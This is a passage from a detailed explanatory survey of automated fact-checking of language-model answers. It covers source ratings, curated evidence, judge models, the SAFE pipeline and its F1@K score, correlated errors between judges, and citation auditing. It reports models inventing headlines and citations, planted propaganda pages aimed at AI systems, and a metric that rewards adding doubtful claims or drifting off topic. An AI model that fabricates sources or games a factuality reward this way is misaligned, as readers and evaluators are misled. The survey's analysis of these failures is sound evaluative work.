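A closed database also can't help with claims outside its subject. A register of trials doesn't list drug prices or regulators' recent warnings. Even a claim about treatment may be too vague to match with a trial. "Vitamin D prevents colds" doesn't specify a dose or a group of people, and trials test particular doses in particular groups. *Decide less, communicate more* (Joseph, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts such underspecified claims among the obstacles to automatic fact-checking in medicine and argues for working out with the user what the claim means.

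### Who decides that a source is reliable

Most ratings apply to whole websites. NewsGuard's journalists score news sites from 0 to 100 on criteria such as whether they publish false information, correct their errors, avoid deceptive headlines and disclose conflicts of interest. A checker can look up these scores instantly. But a site's score is an average over everything it publishes, and it doesn't account for the age of a particular page. For example, Copilot reported a current bird flu vaccine trial because of a 2006 article from the BBC, a site that would score well in any such system.

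Other systems sort sources by type. *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) ranks them in five levels: running code or another direct test, academic papers, official documentation and books, web pages, and the model's own memory. All web pages share the fourth level, so a news agency ranks the same as an anonymous forum, and a weak paper ranks above a careful news report. The system assigns the levels itself, and the researchers used them only to analyse its evidence afterwards.

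The tool by Boonsanong and colleagues uses a model to predict each source's type from the website's name, and users can then exclude a whole type, such as blogs, or a single page. UFO, described in *Evaluating the Factuality of Large Language Models Using Multiple Plug-and-Play Fact Sources* (Huang, Zhu and Wen, 2026), lets users reorder sources or add their own. RealTiCheck also lets users choose the sources. These controls allow a doctor to use only medical papers, but they also allow users to remove every source that disagrees with them.

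The remaining option is to let the language model choose the sources. Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025) tried this in *An Empirical Analysis of LLMs for Countering Misinformation*, using 12 statements about US politics and three small models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku). They told each model whether a statement was true and asked it to support or refute the statement with headlines from ten news outlets, four left-leaning, three right-leaning and three centrist. They ran every statement 160 times and searched a news index for the headlines the models gave.

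The models mostly made the headlines up. The index contained nothing similar to 3,990 of the 4,096 complete citations from GPT-4o mini, 322 of the 344 from Gemini and 1,795 of the 1,805 from Claude. Gaps in the index are unlikely to explain so many missing headlines. GPT-4o mini and Claude also tended to cite the *Washington Post*, the *New York Times* and CNN, and rarely named the three right-leaning outlets. Gemini's lean was less clear because 99.4% of its final texts named none of the ten outlets.

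These models are now old, and they had no web access to look up a headline. The experiment is a good argument against asking a model for sources from memory, but weaker evidence about models that search, since they at least start from pages that exist.

### What happens when the evidence is curated

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of search and selected evidence. The researchers collected the archive of PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organisation, from 2007 to October 2024, and tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on 6,137 claims from the archive. For each claim, the models had to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or answer that there was not enough information.

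Some models had only the claim and the name of whoever made it, and some could also search the web. In another condition, models received summaries of PolitiFact articles. GPT-3.5 summarized each of 24,451 articles, and an embedding model found the three, six or nine closest to the claim. The right article was among the top three for 96% of claims and the top six for 98%. Two people compared 100 of the summaries with the articles and found no major errors.

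The scores below are macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for the six ratings, so a rare rating counts as much as a common one. "Summaries" means six summaries.

| Model | Claim only | Web search | Summaries | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| o1 | 0.38 | not tested | 0.91 | not tested |
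| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | not tested | 0.89 | not tested |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | not tested | 0.38 | not tested |

Across all the models, the summaries raised the score by 233% on average. Without summaries, models built for step-by-step reasoning scored only 0.06 higher than ordinary ones. Web search helped OpenAI's models a great deal but not Google's, which rarely cited a page. Gemini 2.0 Flash cited one for 14 of the 6,137 claims. GPT-4o mini scored lower with search and summaries than with summaries alone.

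DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models can reason well enough and mainly lack the right information. Their design doesn't quite support this, because every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. A model could score well by finding the summary that matched the claim and copying the verdict. The experiment shows that models can look up a professional verdict, but showing that they can reach one themselves would require an experiment without the verdicts. Web search offered a similar shortcut, since 46% of the answers from GPT-4o with search linked to the PolitiFact article on the claim being checked.

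Looking up fact-checkers' verdicts is still useful for political claims and old rumours, because people repeat them for years. But most statements in a language model's answer are new sentences about ordinary facts, and nobody has published a fact-check of them.

The models were also poor at detecting when they lacked evidence. They rated about 90% of claims, and when they instead answered that there was not enough information, the right article was often among the summaries.

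Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that NewsGuard rates nearly 99% of the sources OpenAI's search models cited as generally credible. The sources also leaned left, even with PolitiFact excluded. The measure of political leaning is based on who shared each website's links on Twitter, so it describes a site's audience, not the accuracy or slant of its articles. DeVerna and colleagues leave open whether the lean comes from the models, the search systems, or a relationship between accuracy and political leaning among websites.

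### When there is no evidence yet

Some claims are too recent or too local for anyone to have written about them. Yao and colleagues had GPT-4o write news stories containing deliberate errors, extracted 697 claims from the stories by hand, and asked GPT-4o to judge each claim with and without search results. Search raised the share of correct verdicts with sound reasoning from 49% to 69%. It also raised the share of wrong verdicts from 4.7% to 13%, because GPT-4o declined to give a verdict far less often. Of the 92 wrong verdicts with search, 55 followed irrelevant search results and 27 came from bad reasoning.

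For 114 claims, the search returned nothing. GPT-4o still gave a verdict on 74 of them, and 64 of these were right. Yao and colleagues suspect that the empty results prompted GPT-4o to guess "false", which was likely to be right because 76% of all the claims in the experiment were false. The same guess would work very badly in ordinary use. If 1% of the claims without search results are false, a checker that rejects them all will reject 99 true claims for every false one.

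An empty search can still be informative. One of the stories described a volcanic eruption near Worcester, Massachusetts. If that had happened, every news site would have covered it. Another included a claim that a free rave would take place in a park in Watertown, and a real rave might leave no trace online. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true before the search, and *s* the probability that a search finds evidence if it is true. If searches never find support for false claims, the probability that the claim is true after an empty search is

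*p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ps*).

Suppose *p* is 50%. An empty search lowers the probability to about 1% if *s* is 99%, as it might be for an eruption, but only to 44% if *s* is 20%. (These figures are invented.) A checker would need a rough estimate of *s* to draw any conclusion, and none of the systems above makes one. It is safest for the software to return "not settled" whenever a search finds nothing, without asking the model.

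### When sources conflict or copy each other

Sources often disagree because they date from different days, like the reports of the death toll in Myanmar, and comparing dates resolves these cases. Other disagreements are real, and checkers handle them crudely. The system in *Towards Robust Fact-Checking* (2025) takes a weighted vote among the sources and has only two verdicts. It labels a claim "not supported" whether the evidence is contradictory or missing, so a reader can't tell from the label that experts disagree.

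A more serious problem with voting is that it treats agreement between pages as confirmation, even when one page copied another. Suppose each of three pages has a 10% chance of containing a particular error. The chance that all three contain it is 0.1³, or 0.1%, if their writers worked independently, but 10% if two of the pages were copied from the third. Copying is common, since news sites reprint agency reports and many websites copy Wikipedia.

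Boonsanong and colleagues' tool weights every passage equally and scores a claim's credibility as the share of passages that support it. If two pages copied the same error and a third has the correct figure, the false claim scores 0.67, and the tool displays a sentence with that score in green, for high credibility. Counting pages with the same origin as one source would help, but the software would have to detect reworded copies, and pages don't always credit their source.

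### AI-written pages and planted propaganda

GPT-4 wrote the story about the volcano from a one-line prompt, and included a date and alarmed scientists. Websites that Yao and colleagues call AI "news farms" publish such text in bulk to earn advertising money. A checker may then use a page written by a language model as evidence for the same model's next answer. The claim would look supported even though nobody had checked it. The risk is especially high for invented details, because other pages seldom contradict them. It is unclear how often this happens, partly because AI-written pages are hard to recognise.

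Propagandists can also write text meant for language models to pick up. In a study by Vykopal and colleagues, four assistants cited about 130 disinformation sources in their answers about the war in Ukraine, and around three quarters of these belonged to Russian propaganda outlets such as News Pravda. They connect this with earlier findings by Sadeghi and Blachez of attempts to flood AI systems with false stories. All the study's claims about the war came from Russian disinformation campaigns, so the assistants' searches were likely to find the campaigns' own pages. However, the same would be true for anyone who asks an assistant about such a claim.

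Fact-checks offer some protection. GPT-4o and GPT-5 cited at least one fact-checking site in about 89% of conversations. But every claim in the study had already been debunked. Until fact-checkers cover a new false story, the planted pages may be the only ones that match the query.

### The case for source lists, and against them

A list of approved sources is the most direct defence against planted and automated pages. A propagandist can set up a hundred new websites in a day, but none of them will be on the list. Gordon Crovitz, who runs NewsGuard with Steven Brill, told Stelter that AI companies had not taken steps to "disinfect" their models of foreign disinformation, and gave this as a reason for the new chatbot. Crovitz has a commercial interest, but Vykopal and colleagues' results support his basic point that assistants searching the whole web cite such sites. A list also lets people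 judge reliability in advance, with time to investigate as a trained verifier would, instead of leaving this to a model in the middle of a search.

The usual objection is that the list-maker's bias becomes the checker's bias. The Trump administration and conservative outlets accuse NewsGuard of rating the right unfairly. In February 2026 NewsGuard sued the Federal Trade Commission, a US regulator, alleging that the agency had used its powers to retaliate for low ratings of conservative outlets. The *Washington Free Beacon* complained that Newsmax and *The Federalist* scored lower than the state-owned *China Daily*. NewsGuard replies that its criteria are apolitical and that the chatbot excludes all three outlets. Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute because the list is secret.

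Some evidence suggests that the ratings aren't arbitrary. DeVerna and colleagues repeated their analysis of cited sources with a different list, which combines several sets of ratings, and found much the same pattern. Agreement between raters makes it less likely that the result depends on one company's quirks, though the raters could still share a bias.

The bigger problem for checking ordinary answers may be that most sources have no rating. The ratings that Vykopal and colleagues used cover about 8,000 websites, and even NewsGuard's 36,000 sources are a tiny part of the web. The best source for a claim may be an unrated one, such as a manufacturer's manual, a society for a rare disease or the minutes of a town council. NewsGuard AI also uses only what publishers make freely available, which excludes articles behind a paywall.

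A checker could search the approved list first and turn to the open web only when it finds nothing there. This would cover more claims, but those left for the open web would be the obscure ones, where a planted page has the fewest other pages to compete with. The checker should at least label evidence from the open web as unvetted for the reader, and it could reasonably leave the claim unsettled until a person has looked at the page.

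## Judging whether the evidence supports a claim

After the search, a model compares the claim with the few passages found and gives a verdict. Researchers often call this model the judge. It can be a small model trained for this one task or a general language model that follows written instructions. Either kind makes many mistakes, even when it has the right document. LLM-AggreFact, a widely used public test, combines eleven collections of claims that people labelled as supported or unsupported by a given text. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that the best systems had a balanced accuracy of about 80% in November 2026, compared with 50% for guessing.

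### Small models trained to compare texts

A passage entails a claim if a careful reader would conclude from it that the claim is true. "Pluto is 2,377 km across, about 50 km more than Eris" entails "Pluto is wider than Eris". It contradicts "Eris is wider than Pluto", and it leaves "Eris has more mass than Pluto" open. These three relations correspond to the verdicts supported, contradicted and not settled. An entailment model takes the passage and the claim together as input and computes a probability for each relation. It learns from labelled examples, and it needs little computing power because it doesn't write an explanation.

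AlignScore, from 2023, is one of the earlier models of this kind. MiniCheck followed in 2024. According to Hobbs and Hinson, it showed that a small model trained on synthetic examples could match GPT-4 at this task. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of MiniCheck with seven billion parameters. That version was trained on 14,000 examples from ANLI, a public collection of passages and statements with entailment labels, and 21,000 examples generated by the much larger Llama 3.1 405B.

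Seo and colleagues tested this version on 1,590 examples from 14 collections, after correcting wrong labels and removing ambiguous cases. It scored a macro F1 of 81.2 out of 100, compared with 88.7 for OpenAI's o1, a large reasoning model. The gap was small on the examples from LLM-AggreFact (82.0 to 85.4) but much wider on CoverBench (59.3 to 75.1), where a judge has to work through material such as financial tables.

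Small models have trouble when a verdict takes several steps. For example, a model has to subtract dates to see that "Francis became pope in March 2013 and died in April 2025" supports "Francis was pope for more than twelve years". Better training data help. Seo and colleagues had a language model take a fact from one Wikipedia page, ask a question about it and answer the question from another page. The model then wrote claims that depend on the whole chain. After training on 25,200 such examples as well as ANLI, an eight-billion-parameter model called ClearCheck scored 66.0 on CoverBench, up from 58.5 with ANLI alone.

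In 2026 several companies released "decision models", which answer closed questions with probabilities and generate no text. In November these models held the top five places on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard: Bespoke Labs' Nimble, Cloudflare's Clef, Perplexity's Decider, TypeSafe's Jev and Liquid AI's d1-ultra. Their scores were between 78.5 and 79.5. Some decision models are no longer small; the best version of Nimble has 27 billion parameters, though a version a third of that size scored only 1.7 points lower.

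### Large models with instructions

A developer can also give a general language model the claim, the passages and an instruction to choose a verdict. The model needs no special training and can write out its reasoning for a person to inspect. The instruction matters a lot because it's hard to describe every borderline case of support. Seo and colleagues added nine worked examples to the prompt, which improved nearly every model and raised o1's score from 85.4 to 88.7.

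Hobbs and Hinson compared two decision models with a general-purpose model on 2,992 claims from LLM-AggreFact. They sell GauntletScore, which combines all three models, and keep the models' names secret.

| Judge | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision model A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Decision model B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| General-purpose model | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |
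| GauntletScore | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |

The scores in the last column are close, but the judges make different mistakes. If 50 of 1,000 claims were unsupported, then at these rates decision model A would catch 34 of them and raise about 100 false alarms. The general-purpose model would catch 40 and raise about 193. A strict judge therefore suits users for whom missing an unsupported claim would be serious, but its false alarms would annoy most others.

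A larger model isn't always a better judge. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave four open models the same evidence for each of 300 claims from AVeriTeC. They mixed the dataset's own evidence with passages written for other claims. Each model could answer "supported", "refuted", "conflicting evidence" or "not enough information". The table counts the first three as definite verdicts.

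| Judge | Correct, of 300 | Definite verdicts | Definite verdicts that were right | Seconds per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, 9 billion parameters | 186 | 203 | 75% | 46 |
| Qwen 3.5, 27 billion | 156 | 146 | 81% | 123 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 157 | 159 | 76% | 59 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, 30 billion | 99 | 79 | 72% | 18 |
| Majority of five runs, Qwen 9 billion | 196 | 212 | 77% | 192 |

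The larger Qwen model took almost three times as long and got 30 fewer claims right, mainly because it answered "not enough information" 151 times, compared with 93 for the smaller one. Its definite verdicts were slightly more reliable. Only 45 of the 300 claims lacked enough evidence, so caution lowered a model's score on this sample. It would do less harm in a checker that passes unsettled claims to a person. The researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which may have hurt the larger ones more. Shuffling the passages and taking a majority of five runs changed whether the smaller model was right on 8% of claims, so a small difference in scores is weak evidence that one judge is better than another.

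Models that judge whether evidence supports a claim differ far more in price than in accuracy. Hobbs and Hinson's 2026 system RAIM, which combines ten open models of four to nine billion parameters each, scored about 2.9 points below a leading commercial model at roughly 1/64 of the price. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compares eight language models on 624 pairs of statements and cited sources, and finds no statistically clear difference in how well they judged factual support. But six language models had produced the reference labels, so the test measured agreement with other models.

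A checker can save money by using an expensive model only when cheaper ones have low confidence. In GauntletScore's full test of 29,320 claims, both cheaper decision models rated the same 5,911 claims as supported with high confidence, and they were right about 98.7% of them. The other four-fifths of the claims still needed the expensive model.

### SAFE, step by step

A judge is one part of a longer procedure, usually modeled on SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which uses a language model at every step. *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei et al., March 2024) introduced SAFE.

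1. It splits the answer into single facts with FActScore's prompt.
2. It rewrites each fact so that it makes sense alone.
3. It tests whether the fact is relevant to the user's question and sets irrelevant facts aside.
4. It writes a Google query, reads the results and writes another query based on what it has found, up to five per fact.
5. It labels the fact as supported or not supported by the results.

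In the answer about why Pluto is no longer a planet, SAFE might exclude the statement that Pluto is the largest known dwarf planet by diameter because it is irrelevant to the question. The statement would then not affect the score, even if it were false. This is sensible for comparing models, but a reader deciding which sentences to trust would still want the statement checked.

*PASS-FC* (2025) identifies SAFE's key innovation as repeated searches, with the model reasoning about the results. According to the technology site Neowin, SAFE's developers found it 20 times cheaper than human annotators.

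SAFE's search was also a weak point because it used only the snippets on Google's results page. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) gives the example of Antonio Gasalla. His Wikipedia page has several paragraphs on the plays he appeared in, but the snippets didn't mention them, so SAFE labelled the statement that he had appeared in numerous plays as unsupported. In another case, repetitive and misleading snippets led SAFE to accept the claim that the film *City of God* had 50 Academy Award nominations. BAFE, the tool introduced in the same paper, sends one query and processes the top five results more carefully. It judged both claims correctly, but its developers chose these examples to show its advantages.

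Other developers changed when the checker searches. FIRE lets the model stop searching as soon as it has enough evidence. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* describes a method that skips the search if the model seems confident about a claim. That paper runs all the methods it compares on GPT-4o and reports their F1 scores on false claims.

| Collection | SAFE | FIRE | Certainty and consistency |
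|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| FELM-WK (world knowledge) | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| HoVer (claims needing several facts) | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.76 |

FIRE did better than SAFE on only one of the three collections, so its main advantage is probably that it can stop searching early. The newest method did best on all three, but its own developers ran the comparison, and every method still made many errors on each collection.

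### Turning verdicts into a score

Once a judge has labelled every claim in an answer, developers usually combine the labels into one number. If *S* claims are supported and *N* are not,

precision = *S* / (*S* + *N*).

Because precision alone favours short answers, SAFE's developers added a measure of recall, meaning how much of what the answer should contain is there. Nobody can list every fact that a good answer might include, so they chose a number *K* of supported claims that counts as enough:

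recall = min(*S* / *K*, 1).

The final score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If *S* is zero, the score is zero. For an answer with 45 supported and 5 unsupported claims and *K* = 64, precision is 45/50 = 0.90, recall is 45/64 ≈ 0.70, and F1@K is about 0.79. The table compares this answer at other values of *K* with a shorter answer that has 20 supported claims and no unsupported ones.

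| *K* | 45 supported, 5 unsupported | 20 supported, 0 unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 64 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| 128 | 0.51 | 0.27 |

The shorter answer ranks higher only if *K* is 22 or less. The choice of *K* therefore determines how many errors a longer answer can contain and still rank above a short, correct one.

The score also gives models a reason to guess. As long as *S* is no larger than *K*, the formula simplifies to

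F1@K = 2*S* / (*S* + *N* + *K*).

Adding a claim raises the expected score if its chance of being supported is greater than *S* / (*S* + *N* + *K*), which is half the current score. For the long answer with *K* = 64, that is 45/114, or about 39%. Training a model to maximise F1@K therefore rewards it for adding some claims that are more likely to be wrong than right.

VeriScore sets *K* to the median number of claims extracted from answers to a dataset's questions, so the value depends on which models supplied the answers. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) calls *K* "a semi-arbitrary constant" and reports the number of supported claims instead. *Beyond Precision* (2026) replaces *K* with a list of facts taken from retrieved documents, which at least ties recall to particular content. In *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025), the task is to include every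 claim in a supplied list, so *K* is the length of that list.

None of these formulas corrects a bad label. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) lists irrelevant and repeated claims that VeriScore counted as supported. It also describes a training run in which some responses strayed from the requested subject but still received a high factuality reward.

### Partial support, qualifiers and numbers

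Many errors in judging support occur when a passage supports most, but not all, of a claim. AggreFact-CNN, one of the collections in LLM-AggreFact, pairs full news articles with summaries of several sentences, and a typical bad summary has one wrong detail, such as two sides swapped or a wrong time. Decision model A, which judged each summary as a whole, caught only 21 of the 57 unsupported summaries. GauntletScore caught 33, partly because it checked the summaries one sentence at a time.

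The same strictness caused false alarms on claims from Wikipedia, where GauntletScore accepted 71% of the supported claims and decision model A accepted 88%. In a sample of these false alarms, GauntletScore had often rejected a fair paraphrase or refused to confirm a claim because a trivial detail was missing. Hobbs and Hinson used AI agents to read the sample, and nobody checked the agents' reading.

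A lost qualifier is hard to notice because the claim repeats the passage almost word for word. Suppose a passage reads "The vaccine did not reduce infections among people over 80" and the claim is "The vaccine did not reduce infections". The passage covers only one age group, so it doesn't support the broader claim. Negation can cause similar mistakes. "No study has shown that the supplement is unsafe" doesn't support "Studies have shown that the supplement is safe", because there may have been no studies.

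TypeSafe warns users that Jev may read scope and negation too literally. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models explicitly told to pay attention to both still repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors. The judges in that study were applying grading rubrics, and the researchers couldn't tell whether literal reading or something else caused the errors.

A judge checking a numerical claim has to know how much precision matters. *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 marked claims as false if they contained any rounding, until the researchers changed the prompt to allow it. Most of the claims that a Qwen3 model marked as false had only minor rounding differences. Rounding 1,000.3 to 1,000 is harmless in a news story about attendance but might matter in a laboratory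 report, and the claim alone often doesn't show which standard applies.

A fixed rule does no better. GauntletScore's rule, which compares the numbers in a claim with those in the source, caught 29 unsupported claims but also rejected 107 supported ones, almost four false alarms for each error caught. Dates need particular care because two correct dates can refer to different events, such as the day of an election and the day the winner took office.

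### Verdicts from memory

A language model may recognise a claim from its training and give a verdict without relying on the passage it is given. Deng, Cao and colleagues tested for this in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026). They gave a model a claim and a set of sentences and asked for a verdict and the sentences it was based on. Then they deleted those sentences and asked again, four times in all. A model that used only the text should soon answer that there isn't enough information.

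The table shows results on FEVER, a collection of claims about facts in Wikipedia. The last two columns give the share of the original accuracy that remained, calculated from the published scores.

| Judge | Accuracy with all evidence | Left after one removal | Left after four removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 56% | 32% |
| GPT-4o mini | 87% | 45% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81% | 25% | 2% |
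| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary training on FEVER | 96% | 89% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with evidence removed | 96% | 1% | 0% |

The result after one removal is weak evidence, because another sentence in the set may support the same claim. The result after four removals is stronger evidence. Ordinary training made the model rely much more on memory, presumably because every training example had a definite verdict and the model never learned to decline to give one. Deng and colleagues added copies of the examples with the evidence removed and "not enough information" as the right answer, which almost eliminated the problem. However, this model was right on 75% of claims about the climate, compared with 84% after ordinary training. Some of that difference may come from claims that the ordinarily trained model judged correctly from memory.

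Newer models with an explicit option to decline seem less prone to this. When Pavlíček and colleagues supplied only passages written for other claims, their judges and more elaborate procedures gave a definite verdict on 7% to 14% of claims. A few of those passages may have been relevant by chance.

A verdict from memory is often right, but the source displayed beside it gives false reassurance because the verdict wasn't based on it. The verdict may also be out of date if the facts have changed since the model's training. Yet every judge needs some background knowledge. Seo and colleagues describe an article about "United" and a claim about the "Red Devils". A judge that knows this is a nickname for Manchester United will accept the claim, while a human annotator who doesn't know it might not. About a fifth of the 159 ambiguous examples they found depended mainly on such knowledge. A judge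 should use memory only to understand the words, not to supply the fact being checked, though the boundary isn't always clear.

### When "not found" becomes "false"

SAFE labels a fact "not supported" whether the search results contradict it or don't mention it. *PASS-FC* describes this label correctly, but *FactBench* (2024) wrongly describes SAFE as labelling facts "supported or refuted". The difference matters for the claims about Antonio Gasalla's plays, because a reader of *FactBench*'s description would conclude that SAFE had found evidence against them.

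LLM-AggreFact also has only two labels, and Seo and colleagues merged "contradictory" into "not attributable" for their tests. This makes sense for measuring grounding but works badly for measuring truth, because the evidence found on the web is always incomplete. A judge trained on only two labels can't distinguish a false claim from an unconfirmed one, so the reader doesn't know whether to correct the claim or search for more evidence.

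A third label solves this only if the judge uses it well. In Pavlíček and colleagues' test, the larger Qwen model judged 44 of 105 supported claims correctly, while the smaller one judged 72 correctly. The larger model's frequent use of "not enough information" accounts for much of the difference.

### Whether the judge shares the author's errors

Developers often use a language model to check another model's answers, or even its own. If both models learned the same falsehood in training, the checking model may confirm it. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes by comparing the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, whereas random choices would have matched a third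 of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies.

Suppose that a judge doesn't know the right answer to half (an invented figure) of the questions that the author got wrong. If it accepts any answer that matches its own, it will pass 30% of the author's errors if wrong answers match at the measured rate, and about 17% if they are random. Kim and colleagues found a bias of this kind when they used one model's answers to grade other models. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company.

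Adding more judges helps less than it might seem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right at least 91% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. The researchers convert a correlation *ρ* among *n* judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

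*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

For these three, the result is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. The errors of leading models and small open ones were correlated at only 0.07, so a mixed panel provides more independent evidence. Still, adding independent judges helps little if they are often wrong. The majority vote of the three leading models was 93.3% accurate, compared with 91.5% for a mixed panel of eleven.

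These figures come from multiple-choice questions and pairs of responses. A judge that compares a claim with a passage has an advantage, because it can use the passage to correct its memory. *JuryProbe* (2026) uses this difference by looking for signs that a panel without sources may be agreeing on the same false facts, then sending the risky cases to a checker that has evidence.

Giving models evidence doesn't make their errors independent, though. Pavlíček and colleagues also tested a procedure in which one set of model calls proposes quotations for and against a claim and another model audits them. The verdicts were right 79% of the time with a Qwen auditor and 77% with a Gemma auditor. Using Gemma as the auditor did not make the verdicts more independent of the original Qwen judge. In an earlier trial that used one model in every role, all 22 wrong verdicts were on claims the single judge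 had also got wrong. Some of these shared errors may come from difficult claims or misleading passages, which would affect any reader.

Results conflict on whether cheap and expensive judges tend to make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found that their errors were correlated. A 2026 study of 495 LLM-AggreFact claims, which Hobbs and Hinson summarise, found that the judges had similar accuracy but made different errors. The tasks differed, and having the source text may have made the judges' errors diverge.

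Many products have a model judge its own answers against retrieved passages, but none of these experiments tested that setup. A developer could test it by collecting false claims from the answering model, giving several judges the same evidence for each claim, and comparing how many claims each judge accepts. Using a judge from another company is a reasonable precaution until someone runs this test, though it guarantees little.

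## Checking the citations an answer gives

Many assistants put links after their sentences, which makes an answer look as if somebody has checked it, though usually nobody has. A language model can make up a plausible web address or journal reference, and courts have sanctioned lawyers for filing briefs with invented cases. A product can prevent this by letting the model cite only pages from its own search results, but the model can still attach the wrong page to a sentence. The EBU and BBC found significant sourcing problems in 31% of answers about the news.

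### Four questions about a citation

A tool has to check whether the cited source exists, whether the link leads to it, whether it supports the sentence and whether it is a good source. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on AI and health misinformation, argues that a conventional citation often shows only that the source exists, and sometimes not even that. The link needs a separate check because it can lead to a different source from the one named. *Prompt matters*, a study of chatbot answers about Peyronie's disease, has a category for citations where this happened but the linked page still contained the information.

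| Question | Usual method | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Search databases for the title, authors and year | The databases don't cover a real report or book |
| Does the link lead to it? | Open the link and compare the page with the reference | The website blocks automated visits |
| Does it support the sentence? | Have a judge compare the sentence with the text | The text is behind a paywall, or the judge makes a mistake |
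| Is it a good source? | Look up ratings, the type of source and retractions | Nobody has rated the source |

To look up a scientific paper, a tool extracts the title and other details from the reference and searches databases such as Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. Titles often contain small errors, so the tool needs a measure of similarity. İlter (2026), in *The 17% Gap*, an audit of survey papers about AI, used

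similarity = 100 × (1 − *d* / *m*),

where *d* is the smallest number of single-character changes that turn one title into the other, and *m* is the length of the longer title. A 50-character title with two wrong letters scores 96. İlter accepted scores of 85 or more, treated scores between 50 and 85 as sloppy references to real papers, and called anything lower a "phantom".

Many references include a DOI, a permanent code for a publication. Testing whether the code works isn't enough, because it may belong to another paper. *AI-Powered Citation Auditing* (2025) describes a DOI in an economics reference that led to cancer research. A reference with a wrong DOI may also still cite a real paper. According to *MuninAI* (2026), Rao and Callison-Burch examined references across 931 papers and found that the DOI was consistently the least accurate field.

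Web pages need a different method. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, requested each page and, if the request failed, searched for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web. If the archive had a copy, they classed the link as stale, meaning that the page once existed. If not, they classed it as invented, even though the archive may never have copied a real page.

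*Enhancing Factual Accuracy and Citation Generation in LLMs via Multi-Stage Self-Verification* (García, Shi and Feng, 2025) proposes VeriFact-CoT, a method for improving citations that, unlike the methods above, consults nothing outside the model. It has the model "simulate" a fact-check from memory and then write a plausible source for each claim, such as a hypothetical web address. This is likely to produce invented citations. The paper describes its own experimental results as "fabricated", so its reported improvements are not evidence that the method works.

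The tool tests whether a cited page supports a sentence by giving a judge only the sentence and the page's text, so a true sentence fails if its link goes to the wrong page.

### Citation recall and citation precision

Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of the answer's citations that support the statement they are attached to. Suppose an answer about Pluto cites three pages once each: page A on its discovery, page B on its moons and page C on the New Horizons probe. If only two of those citations support their statements, citation precision is two thirds.

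| Sentence | Cited | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clyde Tombaugh discovered Pluto in 1930. | A | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| Pluto has five known moons. | A, B | Yes, by B | 1 of 2 |
| New Horizons flew past Pluto in 2015 and landed on its moon Charon. | C | No, C has only the flyby | 0 of 1 |
| The flyby came 85 years after the discovery. | A, C | Yes, by A and C together | 2 of 2 |
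| Pluto takes about 248 years to orbit the Sun. | None | No | None |

Three of the five sentences have full support, so recall is 3/5, or 60%. Four of the six citations count, so precision is 4/6, or about 67%. The sentence about Pluto's orbit is true but still lowers recall, because both measures depend only on whether the cited sources support the answer.

A developer can easily raise one measure while lowering the other. If the answer kept only the citation for Tombaugh, precision would be 100% and recall 20%. If it cited all three pages after every sentence, recall would stay at 60% but precision would drop to 4/15, or 27%.

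Precision also depends on the rule for combining sources. Some audits judge each page separately, and neither A nor C alone contains both dates needed to support the 85 years. Under that rule, precision for the same answer falls from 67% to 33%.

### How often citations support the sentence

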